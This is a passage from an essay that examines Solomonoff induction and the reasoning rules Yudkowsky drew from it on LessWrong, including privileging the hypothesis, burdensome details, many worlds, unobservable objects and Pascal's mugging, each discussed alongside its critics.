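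The same difficulty comes up in the dialogue. Laplace's rule predicts the chance of another success from past successes and failures. It also describes a particular kind of world, in which a first billiard ball stops at a random point on a table and each later ball stops to its left or right. Blaine says there is no sharp border between rules for predicting the world and rules for how the world behaves. Ashley thinks this is plainly wrong, because a map is not the territory. Blaine then makes the weaker claim that each good way of predicting corresponds to worlds in which it would work.

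A LessWrong commenter went further and argued that programs don't make statements about the world at all. The equations for force (mass times acceleration) and electrical power (current times voltage) have the same mathematical form, and students have to be taught what the letters stand for. Similarly, a program with a variable named MASS would do the same thing if the name were gibberish. Getting from a successful program to a claim such as "electrons exist" therefore takes human interpretation, and the formalism has no rules for that.

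A defender can answer that physicists have to interpret their equations too. That is true, but it means Solomonoff induction doesn't help us get from prediction to explanation. The objection is serious if Solomonoff induction is meant as a recipe for finding truth, but it doesn't affect its use as a benchmark for prediction.

### Why other methods work, and uses of the ideal in 2025 and 2026

Several practical methods of induction, including minimum description length, can be seen as computable approximations to Solomonoff induction, which might explain their success. But this explanation is useful only if it helps predict which methods will fail, and it may fit every method equally well. As one LessWrong commenter remarked, if AIXI is by definition the best possible agent, then all work on general intelligence approximates it "in a rather useless sense".

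Recent research on neural networks comes closer to this. The puzzle is that large networks have enough adjustable parameters to memorize their training data, yet often do well on new data. In a small example, a rule gives a yes or no answer for each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. If a learner has seen the answers for 64 strings and treats every rule that fits them as equally likely, it can only guess about the other 64, because for each unseen string half of the remaining rules give yes and half give no. To do better, it has to favor some rules over others.

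Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that an untrained network with random parameters is far more likely to compute a simple rule than a complicated one. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with complexity, and the preference for simple ones is strong enough to cancel this growth, much as the Solomonoff prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit. When they changed the networks' starting conditions to weaken this preference, the networks generalized worse on simple tasks. This result is better evidence than the resemblance to the Solomonoff prior alone, because it shows the effect of weakening the preference.

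The result concerns a preference for simplicity, which is only one part of Solomonoff induction. The researchers had to estimate complexity with a computable measure based on compression, and their networks don't consider every program or have the dominance guarantee. The explanation also assumes that the data has simple structure, so it can't show that the world is simple.

The 2025 paper on large language models as computable approximations to Solomonoff induction tries to use the ideal to explain existing systems, while the 2026 Google DeepMind report that treats AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence uses it as a benchmark. Grigoryan's teaching chapter *AIXI and universal intelligence* (2026) covers the theory, its practical approximations and their limits. One of its stated aims is to teach students to distinguish theoretical universal intelligence from the empirical progress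 of deep learning.

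## Rules for everyday reasoning drawn from the formalism

According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on Solomonoff induction, people can learn from the ideal how to reason in the real world. Yudkowsky did the most to turn it into practical advice. He told readers to ask what evidence had singled out a hypothesis in the first place, to treat every added detail as making a hypothesis less probable, to distrust explanations that appeal to minds or magic, and to expect that a better reasoner could learn far more from the same data. Much of this advice follows from ordinary probability theory, without a universal prior.

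### Most of the evidence goes into finding the hypothesis

In *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a murder in a town of a million people, with no witnesses or fingerprints. A detective suggests considering Mortimer Snodgrass as a suspect, having picked his name at random. Yudkowsky thinks this is unfair to Mortimer even if the detective says only that Mortimer *might* have done it.

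An observation provides one bit of evidence for a hypothesis if it is twice as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. Each bit doubles the odds. If everyone in a town of about a million is equally suspect, the odds against Mortimer being guilty are about a million to one. Twenty doublings make the odds about even, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and seven more make his guilt over 99% probable. About three-quarters of the evidence needed for near-certainty is therefore needed just to make his guilt as likely as not.

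Yudkowsky then imagines three detectives who each name a personal enemy. One enemy has brown hair, one has black hair and one is blonde. A witness reports that the person leaving the scene had brown hair, and the police conclude that it was Mortimer, the brown-haired enemy. But if half the town has brown hair, the report provides only one bit of evidence, which raises the probability that Mortimer is guilty from one in a million to one in 500,000.

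The 20 bits come from the town's population, so none of this requires the Solomonoff prior. The prior matters when there is no population to count, as with possible laws of physics. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky says that just locating a hypothesis takes about as many bits of evidence as the hypothesis has bits of complexity. That version relies on program length, which depends on the choice of machine.

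The advice about attention doesn't come from the formalism, because Solomonoff induction considers every program from the start and never has to choose which ones to consider. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a perfectly rational detective could draw names at random, or go through the whole town, without being misled. People are at risk because they have little time and tend to look for confirmation, which is also the reason Yudkowsky gives. If the police could check everyone with little effort, they would be right to consider everyone.

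### Whether Einstein had reason to be sure

In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test general relativity during a solar eclipse. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted his theory, he said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein was entitled to this confidence. Picking the right equations out of 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits of evidence, and with only 20 bits about a hundred candidates would remain. So Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out his equations when he first thought of them. It would be a strange coincidence if he had only just enough, so he probably had much more.

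Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe their theories and are wrong, so Einstein could have just been lucky. Suppose 100 theorists each have 20 bits of evidence, and each picks a different one of the 100 remaining candidates. One of them will be right, although none had reason to be more than 1% confident. Yudkowsky's argument works for someone who repeatedly finds correct theories, since luck can't explain that, but a single success is much weaker evidence.

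In the Google DeepMind position paper *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein had too little data to have discovered general relativity by compressing observations. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. Zahavy credits a creative leap guided by thought experiments.

But a few observations can provide a lot of evidence. Zahavy also reports that the physicist Loránd Eötvös had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration. A theory that let the ratio take any value over a wide range gave this result a probability of roughly one in a billion, so the result counts against it by about 30 bits. But the result doesn't count against Newton's theory with the proportionality added as an assumption, which was the theory Einstein had to beat.

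### What an added detail costs

*Burdensome Details* (2007) draws on experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Another group judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are suspended.

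Yudkowsky advises feeling each detail as a burden and adding improbabilities together instead of averaging them. If one political prediction has a probability of 1/2 (one bit of improbability) and another 1/16 (four bits), the two together have five bits, a probability of 1/32.

That sum assumes that the predictions are independent. In general, a detail adds −log₂ of its probability *given the rest of the story*. If an invasion of Poland would make a suspension of relations 90% likely, the suspension adds only about 0.15 bits. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Burdensome Details*, from a 2011 group rereading of Yudkowsky's essays, each detail should feel as though it drives the probability towards zero. That is bad advice for details that nearly follow from the others.

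Another experiment used a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 65% of the subjects preferred to bet on the sequence green-red-green-red-red-red rather than red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one. Yudkowsky suggests that they should have favored the shorter sequence. Preferring the shorter sequence works here only because the longer one contains it. Five greens in a row, for example, are about 11 times as likely at any given point as four reds in a row.

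*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, 2018) disputes the standard interpretation of experiments on this effect. It treats pure chance, like rolls of a die, as a special case in which people learn nothing from one outcome about the next. If the criticism is right, people reason better than Yudkowsky thought, but a longer story still can't be more probable than a part of it.

*Occam's Razor* gives a rule for comparing rival hypotheses, which is that an extra bit of program must at least double the probability of the data. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning often supplies a version of this rule. Suppose a quarter of burglars wear gloves, and a barehanded burglar leaves no fingerprints one time in eight. The odds start at 3 to 1 against gloves, but a scene without prints changes them to 8 to 3 in favor. The evidence is strong enough to overcome the lower prior for gloves, which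 comes from how burglars behave, not from program length. The Solomonoff prior attempts to set a penalty where no such frequencies exist.

Yudkowsky later warned against a misuse of this reasoning that he called the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at 50% each give 1/64, or about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than people thought. If the first stage had a probability of 50% and each later stage had a probability of 80% given success so far, his overall chance would be about 16%. Anyone who adds up bits for the details of a story can make the same mistake.

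### Explanations that appeal to minds or magic

Yudkowsky's warning about minds and magic combines two arguments. The objection to the witch needs only the rule that probabilities add up to 1. The objection to Thor is less secure and needs a measure of complexity, such as program length. Neither is a reason to avoid explanations that involve people, and "somebody stabbed him" is a perfectly good start to an explanation in a town full of people.

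*Privileging the Hypothesis* also discusses creationists who treat an unsolved problem in evolutionary biology as support for intelligent design. Suppose someone assigns 60% probability to one evolutionary explanation of a trait, 39.9% to another and 0.1% to design. If new evidence rules out the first, and the other two predicted that evidence equally well, the second rises to 99.75% and design only to 0.25%. Doubt about one natural explanation mostly raises the probability of other natural explanations. The calculation is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but it doesn't justify the initial 0.1%, which a creationist would dispute.

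Short names can hide complexity in physics too. A commenter on *Einstein's Arrogance* called Einstein's equation extremely simple because it is just G = 8πT. But G and T both stand for complicated descriptions, G of how spacetime curves and T of matter, energy and momentum. A program would have to spell out both, though it might still be short.

### How much a better reasoner could learn

*That Alien Message* (2008), a story by Yudkowsky, imagines a world where people as clever as Einstein are a thousand times as common as in ours. Stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that is aimed at Earth and carries one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, and they spend years working out that the pattern may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Further pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and people infer much of the senders'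 physics from them. The senders turn out to be slow and not very intelligent, and people eventually outwit them.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He adds that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He names Solomonoff induction as the theoretical limit and lists three restrictions on it. One more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, repeated data add nothing, and one can't learn anything about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it. Even under these restrictions, performance could far exceed that of humans.

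The webcam claim is harder to defend. In 2023 the computational physicist titotal published a detailed criticism of it, interpreting it to mean that the frames would make Newton's theory of gravity very probable and general relativity fairly probable. They argue that each frame mostly repeats the last, and that apples don't visibly attract each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a meter apart would each move only about a nanometer towards the other in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze would exert billions of times more force. The apples' fall fits equally well with a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or with ground that pulls on everything. titotal's pictures of an apple and grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

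Defenders on LessWrong replied that the laws of physics might fit in under a kilobyte of code, while a few images contain megabytes. But the size of the images matters less than whether rival theories predict different images. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's prediction for a falling apple by around one part in a billion, far less than a webcam could detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the program for general relativity were 100 bits longer than Newton's and both predicted the footage equally well. General relativity would then stay about 10³⁰ times less probable however long the apple fell. The rest of the scene, such as the colors of the light, might favor a complete physics that includes relativity, but nobody has shown that it would.

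Yudkowsky's wording can also be read more weakly, as claiming only that the machine has the theory among its hypotheses. Solomonoff induction meets that standard before it sees any frames, because its mixture includes every computable theory. The formalism doesn't specify which hypotheses a machine would find if it had to search for them.

The limit also doesn't account for computing time. Suppose someone encrypts a known text with a good cipher and a 128-bit key. A few hundred bits of the ciphertext usually determine the key, but trying every key at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. Data with more accessible structure can be much easier to decode. In 2022 a LessWrong member posted a file produced by a short program as a mock alien message, and readers reconstructed the program in two days, helped by the file's standard number format.

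Researchers have begun to test AI models on discoveries like Einstein's. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a language model trained only on text from before 1900. Given clues including Einstein's elevator thought experiment, the model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, but it mostly failed to find the new physics. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave another model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law. It produced a different wrong law for each system, whereas Solomonoff induction would favor a single law because the program for that law has to be written only once. These models left much information unused, as Yudkowsky says people do, but their failures don't show how close a better machine could get to the limit.

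### Guesses expressed in bits

A number of bits can look like a measurement when it is a guess. The 20 bits for the murder come from a count of the town's inhabitants, but Yudkowsky made up the figures in *Einstein's Arrogance* to illustrate his argument, and nobody could have calculated the real ones. He supposes that general relativity is a "29.3-bit hypothesis" and asks how likely Einstein was to come across exactly 29.5 bits of evidence.

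One reader answered Hanson with a calculation that depends almost entirely on a guess nobody can check. The reader guessed that one theorist in 1,000 has sufficient evidence and is then right 95% of the time, while the rest choose blindly from 100 million theories. A theorist who turns out to be right would then almost certainly have had sufficient evidence. If the rest had instead narrowed the choice to 100 theories, the same formula would give only about a 9% chance that the successful theorist had sufficient evidence.

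Another reader asked how to use the essay to predict whose theories would fail, and remained confused. The complaint is fair, because nobody can add up a theorist's evidence in advance.

Guessed numbers are easier to defend when events can test them. Giving a political event four bits of improbability means giving it a probability of 1/16, and over many forecasts the logarithmic score will measure how good such guesses are. No event will ever reveal the length of the shortest program for general relativity, so the criticism of guessed numbers applies most strongly to estimates of complexity.

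### What the evidence of influence shows

The vocabulary spread. About 170 posts and comments link to *Occam's Razor*, the earliest from 2007 and the latest from May 2026, and reading groups scheduled it in 2011, 2015 and February 2026. LessWrong's page on Solomonoff induction lists about 80 posts. *Privileging The Hypothesis*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Vladimir_Nesov, made the murder example part of the site's reference material, and a 2013 post adapted the phrase for its title, "Privileging the Question".

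Links are a poor measure of agreement, however, because many of the early ones come from Yudkowsky's own essays and others come from critics, including Bensinger in his case against Solomonoff induction as an ideal. Nor are they evidence that anyone reasoned better. One member called the idea of privileging a hypothesis central to understanding why much of what people call evidence isn't evidence, but people can sincerely feel that they understand more without judging any better. LessWrong has also surveyed its members, but even if longtime readers gave better answers than newcomers, careful reasoners might be more likely to stay. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an outsider, counted Yudkowsky among smart people with preposterous beliefs, but was judging his conclusions rather than these rules.

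LessWrong members applied the murder example to a real case. In 2009 an Italian court convicted Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito of killing Meredith Kercher. A LessWrong essay argued that investigators should have started from the crime scene, where the physical evidence pointed to another man, Rudy Guede, and that suspecting Knox because she seemed odd was privileging a hypothesis. One commenter complained that this reasoning let the essay's author dismiss any evidence against anyone else as noise. Italy's highest court definitively acquitted Knox and Sollecito in 2015. The essay's author had been right, but many people who had never heard of Solomonoff induction also doubted the conviction. And as Hanson said of Einstein, being right once doesn't show that someone had good reason to be sure.

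## Three disputed applications: many worlds, unobservable objects and Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky also used program length to answer questions that observation may never settle, such as whether other worlds exist, or whether a spaceship still exists once it is too far away for anyone to detect. His answers rely on the Solomonoff prior counting the length of a program but not the time or memory it needs, so a hypothesis does not become less probable just because it describes an enormous universe. He had already noticed the awkward consequence that a stranger seems able to dictate what a rational agent does by claiming power over an enormous number of people.

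### Many worlds and the length of the laws

In quantum physics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states that seem to exclude each other. A silver atom, for instance, can be in a superposition of two magnetic orientations, up and down. Its wave function describes the combination, and an equation determines how the wave function changes. But anyone who measures the atom finds it either up or down. The traditional explanation adds a rule that measurement makes the wave function collapse to a single result.

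The many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, omits that rule. The measuring device and the observer join the superposition, so both results occur, and a different version of the observer sees each. A process called decoherence stops the versions from noticeably affecting each other, so each seems to live in its own world.

Critics object that Occam's razor forbids multiplying worlds like this. Yudkowsky answered them in his 2008 essay *Decoherence is Simple*. A program for many worlds contains the laws of quantum mechanics, and the worlds follow from those laws, so the program doesn't have to list them. Physicists found enough evidence to believe that a gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, but he asks how much evidence it would take to believe in 6 × 10²³ separate laws. By this measure, collapse is an additional law, and dropping it makes the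 theory shorter.

He gives two reasons for not counting memory. Longer programs each get less probability because there are more of them to share it, but using more memory doesn't increase the number of programs. He also argues that penalizing size has misled people before, when they invoked Occam's razor against the idea that nebulae were distant galaxies. A month earlier, in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, he had admitted that he remembered reading something like this but couldn't find a source. Supporters of many worlds such as the physicist David Deutsch make a similar comparison with Copernican astronomy, which Aaronson disputes in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. The galaxy case differs from many worlds in that better telescopes eventually showed individual stars in the galaxies, whereas no telescope will show another branch of the wave function.

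Yudkowsky is right that the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize a theory for the number of worlds it implies, but that doesn't settle whether the prior favors many worlds over collapse.

### The cost of picking out a branch

Solomonoff induction predicts the data one observer receives. By 2012, LessWrong commenters were objecting that a program which only calculates the wave function doesn't predict that data, because it describes every result and the observer has seen just one. To count as a hypothesis, the program needs further instructions that pick out the observer's branch and print what the observer sees.

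One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports them. In a lottery with a million tickets, "someone will win" is about a million people and "my friend will win" is about only one, but the second is far less probable because it specifies who wins. Similarly, "both results occur" may be simple, but "I see up" has to specify one of the results.

The table compares the two theories for an observer who has measured 100 atoms, each equally likely to be up or down.

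| What the program must contain | Collapse | Many worlds |
|---|---|---|
| The equation for the wave function and its starting state | Yes | Yes, the same |
| The rule that gives each result its probability | Yes | Yes |
| The 100 results this observer saw | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| A rule for when collapse happens and what it removes | Yes | No |
| Instructions for finding the observer and reading out the observations | Yes | Yes, and for separating one branch from the rest |

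The 100 results take the same number of bits to encode in both programs. In the collapse program, those bits specify how each random event turned out, and in the many-worlds program they specify which branch to follow. So the objection doesn't show that many worlds needs a vast number of extra bits.

A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* thought that such a huge universe would require a longer program, since stating a position in it would take a huge amount of data. Another replied that the program needs only enough information to calculate the next observation, so it can leave out anything the observer hasn't yet seen, such as mineral deposits deep underground. Adding up the programs' weights also cancels the penalty for extra length. According to *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, a LessWrong post, if someone makes a copy of you, a program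 needs one more bit to say which copy you are. That halves its weight, but there are now two such programs, so the total is unchanged. A trillion identical copies would add about 40 bits to each program and multiply the number of programs by a trillion, so the total would again stay about the same.

Both theories need the rule for probabilities, known as the Born rule. Suppose the atoms instead come out up 90% of the time. A program that treats the two branches as equally likely loses one bit per measurement. A program with the Born rule loses about 0.47 bits on average, so after 1,000 measurements it has lost about 530 fewer bits. One commenter on *Decoherence is Simple* thought this was a reason to prefer collapse, because collapse at least has a coherent account of the Born rule. Another answered that collapse states the rule without explaining it, and that many worlds could do the same.

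The remaining difference is between the collapse rule and the instructions for separating a branch. Some critics say these are practically the same. A program that follows one observer through the wave function has to choose a result at each measurement, ignore the others and adjust the remaining probabilities, which is what collapse does. Defenders reply that every quantum program already has to keep track of superpositions and extract an observer's data from them, so many worlds adds nothing. Nobody has written out either program in full, and either could be shorter, depending partly on the universal machine.

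Even a known difference in program length would be odd evidence, because no observation can change the relative weights of two programs that predict the same data, and swapping the weights wouldn't change any forecast. Some physicists have proposed versions of collapse that depart slightly from ordinary quantum mechanics, which experiments can test. For versions that predict the same observations as ordinary quantum mechanics, length is the only basis Solomonoff induction gives for choosing between the programs.

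The result also depends on not penalizing programs for the memory they use. One commenter wasn't convinced by this choice, and thought that a penalty that grew very slowly with memory would hardly affect most judgments but might change whether many worlds or collapse is favored. Yudkowsky called the complaint about extra worlds "bad math". That is fair if the complaint is about program length, but measuring only program length needs a separate justification.

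### The spaceship beyond the horizon

*Belief in the Implied Invisible* deals with things that nobody can ever observe again. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, a spaceship that travels far enough will cross a horizon beyond which no signal from it can reach us. Yudkowsky asks whether we should think it vanishes when it crosses.

He says no, because the known laws imply that the ship continues to exist. A program in which it vanishes needs those laws plus an instruction to delete things at the horizon. If that instruction takes 30 bits, the program with it has about a billionth of the weight of the program without it. No evidence can change that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions about everything we will ever see.

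Yudkowsky doesn't think this justifies believing in just anything invisible. He distinguishes the *implied* invisible, which follows from laws we have already tested, from the *additional* invisible, which we would have to assume separately. The continued existence of a photon sent into empty space is implied. Claims that the photon hit a speck of dust or that a monster ate it are additional. We have no reason to raise the probability of such claims above its prior value.

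Yudkowsky had said that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy. One commenter answered that conservation is a generalization from cases people have examined, so it can't settle what happens in a case nobody can examine. That is a good objection to citing the law as proof, but it doesn't affect the argument from program length, which depends only on the exception taking extra code. Another commenter said that the positions of all the particles are as much a part of the program as the laws. This is correct for any positions the program has to specify, as Yudkowsky allows, but a program that deletes the photon has to specify the same ones.

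A third commenter believed that nothing exists beyond the regions that can affect us or that we can affect, but saw no point in arguing about it, since both sides expect the same experiences. This agreement is central because Solomonoff induction predicts only experiences.

A small model shows how little the formalism depends on the ship. Imagine a universe that is a row of cells, where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbors. An observer sits at cell 0. One program updates the whole row at every step and prints the state of cell 0. Another program works backwards from cell 0 to the three cells that determined its state one step earlier, then to the five cells that determined those, and so on back to the start. It never calculates a cell too far away to have affected the observer. The two programs use the same law, could be about equally long and print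 the same data. In a universe like ours, the backward program would never calculate the ship after it crossed the horizon, so it would need no instruction to delete the ship.

So the penalty applies to an explicit law of vanishing, but not to a program that leaves the ship out because no prediction depends on it. Yudkowsky could reply that both programs contain the same law, which covers every cell whether or not anyone calculates it. He reasons similarly about the photon, first assigning probability to the laws and then considering what they imply. That is a sensible way to reason about the world, but the second step treats a line of code as a general truth about things outside the computation, and a method that only predicts observations does not need that step.

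*Law without law* (2017) takes the predictive reading much further. Its single postulate is that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer will see next. The theory assumes no external world or physical laws, but it predicts that observers will see what looks like an external world with simple laws. Someone who accepted it could use Solomonoff's mathematics without taking the ship's existence as a basic fact. Yudkowsky, by contrast, holds in *The Fabric of Real Things*, a later essay, that a statement can be true without being testable. His other example is the claim that particles in the center of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on a certain day in 2003, which he considers meaningful and false even though nobody will ever check it.

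The question could have practical consequences. Yudkowsky imagines launching a ship to found a colony so far away that its people could never send a message back. Someone who cares about those people needs to know whether they will exist. The case for launching the ship therefore depends on having goals about the world as well as beliefs about it. An agent like AIXI has goals only about its own inputs, so the answer would not matter to it. Dai described this limitation in 2002.

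### Pascal's mugging

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, some of whom would reward the opposite behavior, so the infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* describes a version with finite stakes. A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars.

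The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. Yet a very short program can calculate any of these numbers. The stranger's story is complicated, so its probability is extremely low, but adding another arrow vastly increases the number of victims while making the program only slightly longer.

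The table uses smaller numbers and made-up lengths. In it, a story about a stranger who will save lives for five dollars takes 1,000 bits, and each further level of exponent takes ten more.

| Lives the stranger would save | Program length | Prior probability | Lives × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 bits | about 10⁻³⁰⁴ | about 10⁻³⁰³ |
| 10^10 | 1,020 bits | about 10⁻³⁰⁷ | about 10⁻²⁹⁷ |
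| 10^(10^10) | 1,030 bits | about 10⁻³¹⁰ | about 10^9,999,999,690 |

The first two stories add a negligible amount to the expected value of paying. The third outweighs everything else in an ordinary decision combined, and a fourth with one more exponent would make the third negligible. Someone adding up the stories to calculate the expected value would never reach a stable total. If paying killed that many people in the fourth story, the total would go from hugely positive to hugely negative, and a fifth story could make it positive again.

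Predictions don't have this problem, because no program can give the next bit a probability above 1, so the contributions of long programs shrink along with their weights. The problem arises when an agent multiplies the weights by values that have no upper limit. AIXI as Hutter defines it avoids this, because its rewards are bounded and it adds them up over a finite horizon.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought the stranger was as likely to do harm if paid as if refused. Another replied that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. For these possibilities to cancel out, their probabilities would have to match almost perfectly. With 10^(10^10) lives at stake, a difference of one part in 10^1,000 would still determine whether paying had the higher expected value. Other readers noted that anyone who gave in to such threats would soon face many more. That is a good practical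 reason for a person not to pay, but the expected value sum still does not converge.

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story with a mugger who stresses that his powers are finite. Yudkowsky later complained that the reward in this version, a quintillion days of happiness, was too small, because he could give the offer a probability below one in 10¹⁸. He also regretted inventing the name, because people began to use it for any appeal with high stakes, even if the probability wasn't low. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Pascal's mugging* calls this use incorrect.

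### De Blanc's proof and limits on utility

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that it is general. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data. He requires only that each probability be at least some positive amount that a computer could calculate. If the agent's utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers, is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every action is undefined.

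The proof uses the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints when they are all run on the same input. As *n* increases, this maximum exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc constructs hypotheses that fit all the data so far and whose outcomes have utilities at least as large as these maximums. The probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink only about as fast as a computable function does. Infinitely many terms in the sum therefore have a size of at least 1, so it can't converge.

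De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing. If utility is computable and has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because the hypotheses that cause the problem are consistent with everything the agent has seen. This paper assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The theorem might not apply to a utility function over the world itself. De Blanc also mentions dropping some computable hypotheses or using an uncomputable utility function, but thinks the simplest solution may be to put a limit on utility.

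A limit on utility makes the expected utility sum converge, since the probabilities add up to at most 1, but it doesn't always lead to sensible choices. With a limit equal to the value of 10⁴⁰⁰ lives, a story with a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ could still have an expected value of up to 10¹⁰⁰ lives. A much lower limit would prevent the mugging but would also affect more ordinary choices. Suppose that saving N lives has utility N/(N + 10¹⁰), which can never exceed 1. Saving 10¹¹ people for certain then has a utility of 0.91, while a 90% chance of saving ten times as many has an expected utility of 0.89. The agent would choose to save the smaller number, although the gamble saves nine times as many people on average. Some people will find that acceptable, but anyone who thinks each life matters equally, however many others there are, will object to it.

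### Penalties for size and for influence

In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky considered reducing the probability of hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory. He called this a "hack" that solves the problem but may not be true. Simulating a rough version of his own mind would take far less computation than simulating the whole quantum universe, and painting the galaxies on a backdrop would take less than including them. A strong enough penalty would make him believe in these simpler simulations. It would also undermine his case for many worlds, so he can't use it against the mugger and still hold that a theory loses no probability for describing a larger universe.

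Robin Hanson proposed a different penalty in the comments. In a universe of N people, only a few can decide the fate of all the rest, so the prior probability that you are one of them should be around 1/N. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. It lets the universe be as large as its laws imply and reduces only the probability of having great influence over it. Multiplying N lives by a probability of 1/N cancels out the size of the stranger's claim.

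Yudkowsky examined the idea in his 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*. The Muggle of the title applies the penalty so strictly that no evidence can change their mind. The mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and opens a fiery gap in the sky to prove his powers. The Muggle still refuses, because overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take around 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. Later a colleague finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The Muggle rejects these too, because they would allow our descendants to create a googolplex of people, which would give us too much influence.

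The penalty causes no such trouble in the universe as astronomers describe it. Yudkowsky supposes that its future could contain about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 10¹¹ people have lived on Earth so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of the few who can affect that whole future at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this takes 226 bits of evidence, and he says human eyes supply about a megabit per second.

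Yudkowsky also concluded that the Muggle should have paid. If the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely with a real wizard than without one, the probability that the offer is real rises from 1/N to a billion/N. The expected benefit is then a billion lives, whatever N is, so the decision depends on the strength of the evidence. He thought this less stupid than ignoring the sky, but found it suspicious that someone would hand over money while considering the offer almost certainly false.

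The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. An offer to save N lives with probability 1/N saves one life on average, so the expected total for an endless list of such offers with different values of N is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for program length, which makes later offers add less to the total.

The Solomonoff prior doesn't seem to supply Hanson's penalty automatically. One LessWrong commenter thought the penalty sounded a lot like the one for the extra bits needed to locate yourself among all the people in the universe. Picking one person out of N does usually take about log₂ N bits, which reduces the weight by a factor of N. But "the person whose choice decides everyone's fate" is a short description however many people there are, and a program might use something like it to find that person's observations. The penalty would then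 almost disappear for the person it is meant for. Hanson's argument needs the additional assumption that you are a random member of the population.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still considers a prior that penalizes large effects the most promising way to justify refusing to pay the mugger. It accepts that such a prior wouldn't rule out every long-shot gamble and that evidence might override the penalty.

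Yudkowsky would respond to the gap in the sky by reconsidering his prior. If he had given a claim odds of a quadrillion to one against, and then saw evidence a billion times more likely if the claim were true, he would suspect that the original odds were wrong, because people can't work out everything their assumptions imply. He wouldn't just multiply the two numbers and remain a skeptic. He described this response as non-Bayesian and left the problem "wide-open". An exact Solomonoff inductor would never respond this way, since it makes no mistakes in calculating its prior. Yudkowsky had noticed the conflict in 2007, when he wrote that by refusing to pay he had implicitly declared that his mind didn't work by Solomonoff's logic, at least as he had described it.

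## Problems raised by those who accepted the ideal

Some of the hardest questions about Solomonoff induction came from people who thought it was broadly correct. In June 2012 Dai, who had discussed Solomonoff's prior on mailing lists for over a decade, published *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* on LessWrong. He thought the method was clearly "on the right track", but he had puzzled over its problems for several years without much progress. His main worry was worlds that no program can describe. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a stranger worry, about what some of the short programs might contain.

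### A box that answers uncomputable questions

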